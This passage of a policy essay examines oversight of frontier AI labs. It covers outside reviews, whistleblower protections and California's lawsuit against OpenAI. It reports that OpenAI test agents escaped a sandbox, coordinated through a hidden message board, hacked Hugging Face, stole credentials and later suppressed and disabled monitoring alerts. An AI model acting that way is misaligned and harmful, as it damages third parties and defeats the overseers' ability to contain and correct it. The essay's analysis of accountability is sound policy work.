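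METR had been just as blunt about Anthropic's February report, saying in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of using AI to do AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the findings led some people in the field to call for regulation.

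None of these reviews could make Anthropic do anything, but they reached people who might. They also stated precisely which of the company's claims the evidence supported, which a grade based on published documents can't do.

Outside checks can also bring practical changes. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have planned to do so anyway, but the timing is encouraging.

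Congress has had less success getting information from Anthropic. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked the company about several security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter on September 2, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the answers insufficient because Anthropic hadn't released the logs he requested or said how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Anthropic doesn't have to answer a single member's letter, and it showed METR unpublished material by choice.

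### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 1, two days after Greg Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the summer's hack, according to Mowshowitz, and Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators.

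OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It repeated the charge publicly but gave no further evidence. The three replied in a letter that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone beyond what their jobs required. Balesni said he had been arranging a commitment among several labs to keep their models' reasoning understandable to people, with the knowledge of OpenAI's executives and board. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error had left it available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

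Wang's account has little to do with evaluators, so OpenAI may have had a separate reason in each of the three cases. It could also have used minor lapses as an excuse to remove people it found inconvenient, and the timing makes that suspicion reasonable. Someone would need to see the messages and the company's rules on sharing information to know which explanation is right. OpenAI could show both to Kolter's committee without publishing anything confidential.

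Both sides might also be sincere. If OpenAI told researchers to help an evaluator but never said which documents they could share, a researcher could break a rule while doing her job. A written list of what staff may tell each assessor would protect both the company and the employee. The rules on approved contacts now provide some of this protection, but by limiting who may speak. Whatever OpenAI intended, other employees have seen three colleagues who worked with evaluators lose their jobs, and some will be more careful about what they say to future evaluators.

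### What protects an employee who speaks

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. This caused a scandal. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up anonymous ways of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The Verge reported that they considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because those laws concern illegal activity, while much of what worried them wasn't regulated.

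Several companies have since improved their internal rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and OpenAI says staff may report to government agencies and use an anonymous line. Anthropic has also published its policy. According to AIWI, a group that Karl Koch founded to support AI whistleblowers, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs when OpenAI's 2026 policy appeared. Outsiders can criticise a published policy, but the company still investigates complaints about itself.

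California's SB 53 protects employees whose work deals with the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. Suppose a researcher at Harbour, the hypothetical lab, finds that it skipped a test listed in its own safety framework. If she tells the attorney general, Harbour may not punish her for it. If she tells an embedded assessor, the law doesn't clearly protect her, because the assessor isn't a public official. Legislators wrote the law before labs had embedded assessors, and they could easily add them to the list of recipients.

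### Leaving or staying

Other employees resigned and spoke out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to the risk rose sharply. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

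Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because outsiders rely on the reports he was responsible for. But "broken" is an impression, and OpenAI can deny it without disproving anything. Others could check a departing employee's claim that managers rejected a particular test on a particular date, though a confidentiality agreement may prevent the employee from making it.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). The argument for leaving is strong if the safety team mostly makes a company look responsible. Its members then help the company recruit talented people and reassure lawmakers, but can't stop a release. Someone who leaves can also speak more freely, and can work for an evaluator or a government that badly needs people who know how labs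 operate.

The argument for staying is that somebody will do the job anyway. If forty of Harbour's fifty safety researchers resign, Harbour may replace them with people who object less, and METR will have fewer people inside the company who know where to look. Labs also now work so fast that former employees' knowledge goes out of date within months. Employees who stay can still voice their concerns publicly. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

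Employees have most power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when their threat to leave brought Altman back. Nobody has organised a threat on that scale over safety. A single resignation attracts press coverage, but the lab loses only one employee. The choice between staying and resigning therefore depends partly on whether an employee can still change decisions from inside, and dismissals like those at OpenAI make it less likely that anyone who works with outsiders can.

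### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported that October that at least seven nonprofit groups had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. These groups do much of the public checking of AI companies, including the AI Safety Index and the review of OpenAI's restructuring agreements by the campaign Not For Private Gain.

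Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and documents about SB 53, the safety bill Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He also said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena.

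Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said several groups had begun to oppose the restructuring after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying them and whether they were coordinating with him. The question was legitimate, since a rival who secretly funds supposedly independent critics misleads the public. Musk had openly given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. Encode and the Midas Project said he did not fund them.

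Answering a question about funding, however, requires financial records and perhaps correspondence with Musk's representatives, not a critic's conversations with reporters or his messages about a bill unrelated to Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's senior staff, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, and a former employee who reads about it may decide not to call the group.

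### Political money

AI companies and their leaders also spend money to influence which politicians will regulate them. Leading the Future, the group backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. One of its early ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir. The group is free to do this, but voters who saw that ad would have had to look up its sponsor to learn that the AI industry was paying for it because of an AI law.

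Meta has set up its own political groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them that year. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, though he also had interests in cars, rockets and other industries. Anthropic has given $20 million to the other side, and it too has an interest in the result, since it may find strict rules easier to follow than a smaller competitor would.

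Brockman gave his own money, which blurs the line between a company and its leaders. OpenAI's board didn't have to approve the gifts and its shareholders can't ask for the money back, but a legislator who opposes OpenAI still has to consider his donations. Election law requires the groups that receive such donations to disclose their donors, though the public often learns who paid only after the advertisements have run. Companies could partly address this by publishing a list of their senior executives' large political donations alongside their own, with the AI bills that the recipients support or oppose.

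## The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

An attorney general can subpoena records that a company wouldn't agree to show an embedded assessor, and can sue if the answers are unsatisfactory. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI after its test agents hacked another company in July 2026. He sued on November 16, and California was the first state to go to court over the attack, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

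### The attack

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't released, according to City & State PA (2026). It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computer environment that should have had no internet connection. Agents running on the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when agents that should have been working separately began using an improvised message board, according to a timeline by Not For Private Gain. A team at OpenAI noticed the board that month but didn't understand its significance. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI's repair happened to wipe the board.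 OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Over roughly two and a half days they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Some also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems.

Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI says it learned that its agents were responsible only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but has acknowledged that this software did not run on these tests.

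OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and later called it a "warning shot". It restricted access to the unreleased model, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more resources into stopping misbehaving agents. It also published a technical report and commissioned the six-day investigation that METR took part in. In September it published a framework for disclosing such events, which, according to Reuters, favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

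Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer. Meta said in August that a "misconfiguration" had let one of its models reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Irregular, a firm hired by Meta, was testing the model's hacking ability at the time, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline (2026). Not For Private Gain says that the Anthropic and Meta models were accidentally run without a sandbox, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of one. Companies were hacked either way, but the difference suggests that OpenAI's agents were harder to contain. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of them.

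### What OpenAI admits and what California alleges

The California Department of Justice makes the allegations in its complaint "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. No court has ruled on any of them. The table compares the allegations with what OpenAI has said.

| | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its test agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
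| Warning signs | Staff saw the message board in May and linked suspicious activity to the tests in June | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped |
| Monitoring | Its reasoning monitors did not run on these tests | It had assured the public that it watched such tests constantly |
| Other incidents | It has disclosed several and says none was as severe | It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing |
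| The investigation | It has briefed Bonta's office several times | It answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted messages |

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody, but others were serious. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), agents took data from Australian government websites, and some reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems.

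Federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer, but prosecutors generally have to prove that somebody meant to do it. OpenAI says no human directed the agents. The two laws Bonta chose don't require him to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen.

### Proving deception

California's Unfair Competition Law bars business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. As in the other states' suits over ChatGPT, the main test for deception is whether the company's statements were likely to mislead people. California doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that any particular person believed the statements and lost money.

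OpenAI's safety statements are therefore central to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The agents then escaped from a sandbox during tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If staff knew about the gap while OpenAI was promising close oversight, a court could easily find the promise misleading.

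OpenAI has several possible defences. Courts tend to excuse vague praise such as "robust", which is a matter of opinion, but "constant oversight" is a factual claim, so the wording of each statement will matter a great deal. OpenAI could argue that some of its statements described the products it sells, which have safeguards that its test models lack. It could also argue that the statements didn't mislead ordinary consumers, because hardly any ChatGPT users have ever thought about sandboxes.

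OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that statements about its internal conduct are outside the law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike under the same statute over its public claims about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the claims were commercial speech, which gets less protection under the First Amendment, because Nike had made them to its customers to help sell shoes. OpenAI's claims about testing are similar if it made them partly to reassure customers.

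The state also notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps show that the company could foresee one.

### Proving a public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something that a whole community, or a considerable number of people, has a right to enjoy. The traditional example is a factory whose smoke makes a neighbourhood unpleasant to live in. California has to prove that OpenAI's testing created such an interference, and that the harm outweighs the social value of what OpenAI was doing.

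Testing whether a model can hack has considerable value, because a lab needs to know before it releases the model. The state argues that such testing has much less value without proper containment. The state may find it harder to meet the requirement that a considerable number of people were affected. Hugging Face is one company and could sue for its own losses. Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of disrupting local organisations and services, so it will need evidence of how many Californians the disruption affected.

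California has applied nuisance law broadly before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Other people bought and applied that paint, whereas OpenAI ran the tests itself, which makes it more like the factory. But the lead was still on the walls when the court ruled. OpenAI says it has fixed much of what went wrong, so the state will have to show that the danger continues.

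OpenAI's later publications may help the state do so. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Whether the suit singles out OpenAI

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found. He is right that other labs have the problem, since Anthropic and Meta admitted to hacks, and Bonta has sued neither. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so he may yet sue others.

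The reply is a weak legal defence. A driver can't escape a speeding fine by pointing out that others were speeding too. Bonta also has reasons to start with OpenAI, which is based in California and had the larger incident. The deception claim depends on what each company told the public, so Anthropic or Meta would be liable only if its own tests contradicted its public assurances.

The reply may even hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab has identified the problem, a careful lab should have expected it. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch test models, or simply instruct the models to behave. But poor practice across an industry doesn't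 excuse any one company.

The reply is more convincing about the remedy. A court order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test as they do now, and might slow OpenAI down. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, suggests that an order could send a signal to rivals, but they would have no legal duty to obey the order.

### What counts as a violation

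The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and California is seeking it from both OpenAI's company and the nonprofit that controls it. The statute doesn't define a violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as one, as in Florida's suit. The first row below uses the number of losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted. The numbers of people in the other two rows are invented.

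| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each Californian who read a misleading safety page | 40,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Each user OpenAI deceived | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it takes in $200,000 in less than three minutes and $2.5 billion in about 23 days.

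When a company has deceived the public, California courts have usually counted violations by the number of people or communications involved. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard false statements, however many that person heard. In a later case about pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge imposed a $1,250 penalty for each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications, about $344 million in all. An appeals court cut this to $302 million in 2022 because the state hadn't proved what the company's sales staff said in conversation.

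The same need for proof will limit Bonta. He can't multiply $2,500 by the number of ChatGPT users in California, because most of them have probably never seen a statement about OpenAI's test environments. He would need records showing how many people OpenAI's assurances reached. The judge can also set the penalty far below the maximum after considering how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much money the company has. The 80 losses of control are easier to count, but they aren't false statements, so they would matter mainly if the court found the testing itself unlawful or unfair.

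### What an order could do

The state is also asking for an order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it has already strengthened both. An order would bar it from weakening them again when a deadline approached, which a promise to reporters can't do. Intentionally breaking such an order can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately, so one breach lasting a year could cost about $2.2 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but a judge can also hold a company in contempt and question its managers about why they disobeyed.

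Writing a useful order will be difficult. A requirement to use a particular monitor may be out of date within a year, and if the order requires only that testing be "safe", the parties will be back in court arguing over what that means. The judge could instead require OpenAI to keep certain records, report every escape to the state by a deadline, and let an outside expert check that it has done both.

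Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might also produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The most interesting documents would be those behind the June 27 advice that OpenAI didn't need to stop the tests. Discovery might also show whether anyone told the nonprofit's safety committee about the earlier escapes. Musk's lawsuit brought out testimony about that committee that OpenAI had never volunteered. But much of what OpenAI hands over may stay confidential, and if the parties settle early, the public may learn very little.

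### The federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an industry-wide investigation after the attack, according to Myrow. In October it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such investigations can take years, and the FTC doesn't appear to have announced any charges.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can get an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy, without paying a fine. In 2019 the FTC found that Facebook had broken that settlement, and the company paid $5 billion. An early order can therefore matter far more than it first seems to, though the FTC took seven years to enforce Facebook's.

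The European Commission may move sooner. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on annualized third-quarter revenue, 3% would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic.

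The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think such testing falls under the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument seems weaker for OpenAI than for a lab that tested only unreleased models, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. But the exemption could still protect OpenAI if the unreleased model did most of the hacking.

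### Whether the lawsuit teaches labs to say less

In his complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's later admissions to argue that its public assurances were false. The admissions include a research report OpenAI published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI probably didn't have to publish that report, and unfortunately the complaint could lead a cautious lawyer to advise a lab against publishing similar research.

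Labs have good reason to stop making false assurances, and the public loses no accurate information when they do. But if they stop publicly admitting problems, everyone else will find it harder to learn what goes wrong. Other labs could, for example, use OpenAI's November findings to check their own monitors.

Whether a lawsuit like this one makes labs quieter depends on how much more it costs to be caught hiding an incident than to admit it. Suppose Harbour, the hypothetical lab, finds that its agents briefly entered a supplier's network. Admitting it would cost $50 million in legal bills and lost sales, and being caught hiding it would cost $200 million. If Harbour cared only about money, it would stay silent when it thought the chance of discovery was below 25% (50 / 200). If lawsuits based on admissions raise the cost of admitting the incident to $80 million, the threshold rises to 40%.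 But if courts also punish concealment, so that being caught costs $400 million, the threshold falls to 20%, and Harbour becomes more likely to speak up than it was before the lawsuits.

California's complaint makes both disclosure and concealment riskier for companies. It relies on OpenAI's admissions, but it also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation and, according to NPR, of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta could do more to encourage disclosure by seeking heavy penalties for the assurances and the alleged stonewalling, and by telling the judge that OpenAI deserves credit for what it published voluntarily.

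Nike's experience partly supports the worry. After the 2002 ruling, it withheld its next corporate responsibility report. The case settled in 2003, and in 2005 Nike resumed reporting in more detail than before, listing more than 700 factories that made its products. Activists and universities that bought its clothing had kept pressing for information, so a lab under less pressure might stay quiet for longer.

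Since July, OpenAI has published its technical report and the November research, let METR publish criticism of its monitoring, and announced its embedded assessors on the day Bonta sued. Nearly all of this predates the suit, but much of it came after the state began investigating in September, so the threat of legal action didn't silence the company. Three weeks is too short to judge the effect of the lawsuit itself.

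The suit has already made public a count of more than 80 losses of control, which NPR reports is higher than either OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI gave the count to an official who could use it in court, and the public learned it only because he included it in the suit.

### Reports that don't depend on goodwill

OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, so the company can change it. According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If reporting were a legal duty, a lab's disclosures would depend less on how much its lawyers thought a lawsuit might cost.

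California has such a duty in SB 53, but it probably doesn't cover most incidents like this one. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Labs must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that hacking Hugging Face met neither condition. This gap may be one reason Bonta relied on older laws. Legislators could close it by requiring labs to report any escape in which an agent enters somebody else's system, whether or not it hurts anyone.

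Aviation offers a way to protect candour at the same time. US airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its conclusions about the cause. Nobody can use those conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a separate confidential system can often avoid a penalty if the mistake wasn't deliberate. An AI version could require labs to report agents' escapes promptly, and keep investigators' conclusions out of court without keeping the records from the people harmed. California's evidence rules already protect repairs in a similar way. The state can't use the safeguards OpenAI added after July to prove that the company was negligent earlier, but that rule generally doesn't cover a report explaining what went wrong.

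A duty also needs a penalty that a large company would notice. Adding SB 53's maximum of $1 million to the $200 million cost of being caught would lower Harbour's threshold for silence only from 25% to 24.9%. Raising the chance of discovery would do much more to discourage silence. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, but OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and nobody outside a lab will notice that kind of attack. Finding those cases requires auditors with access to internal records. Reuters reports that members of Congress have proposed compulsory independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that a comprehensive AI bill is still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.
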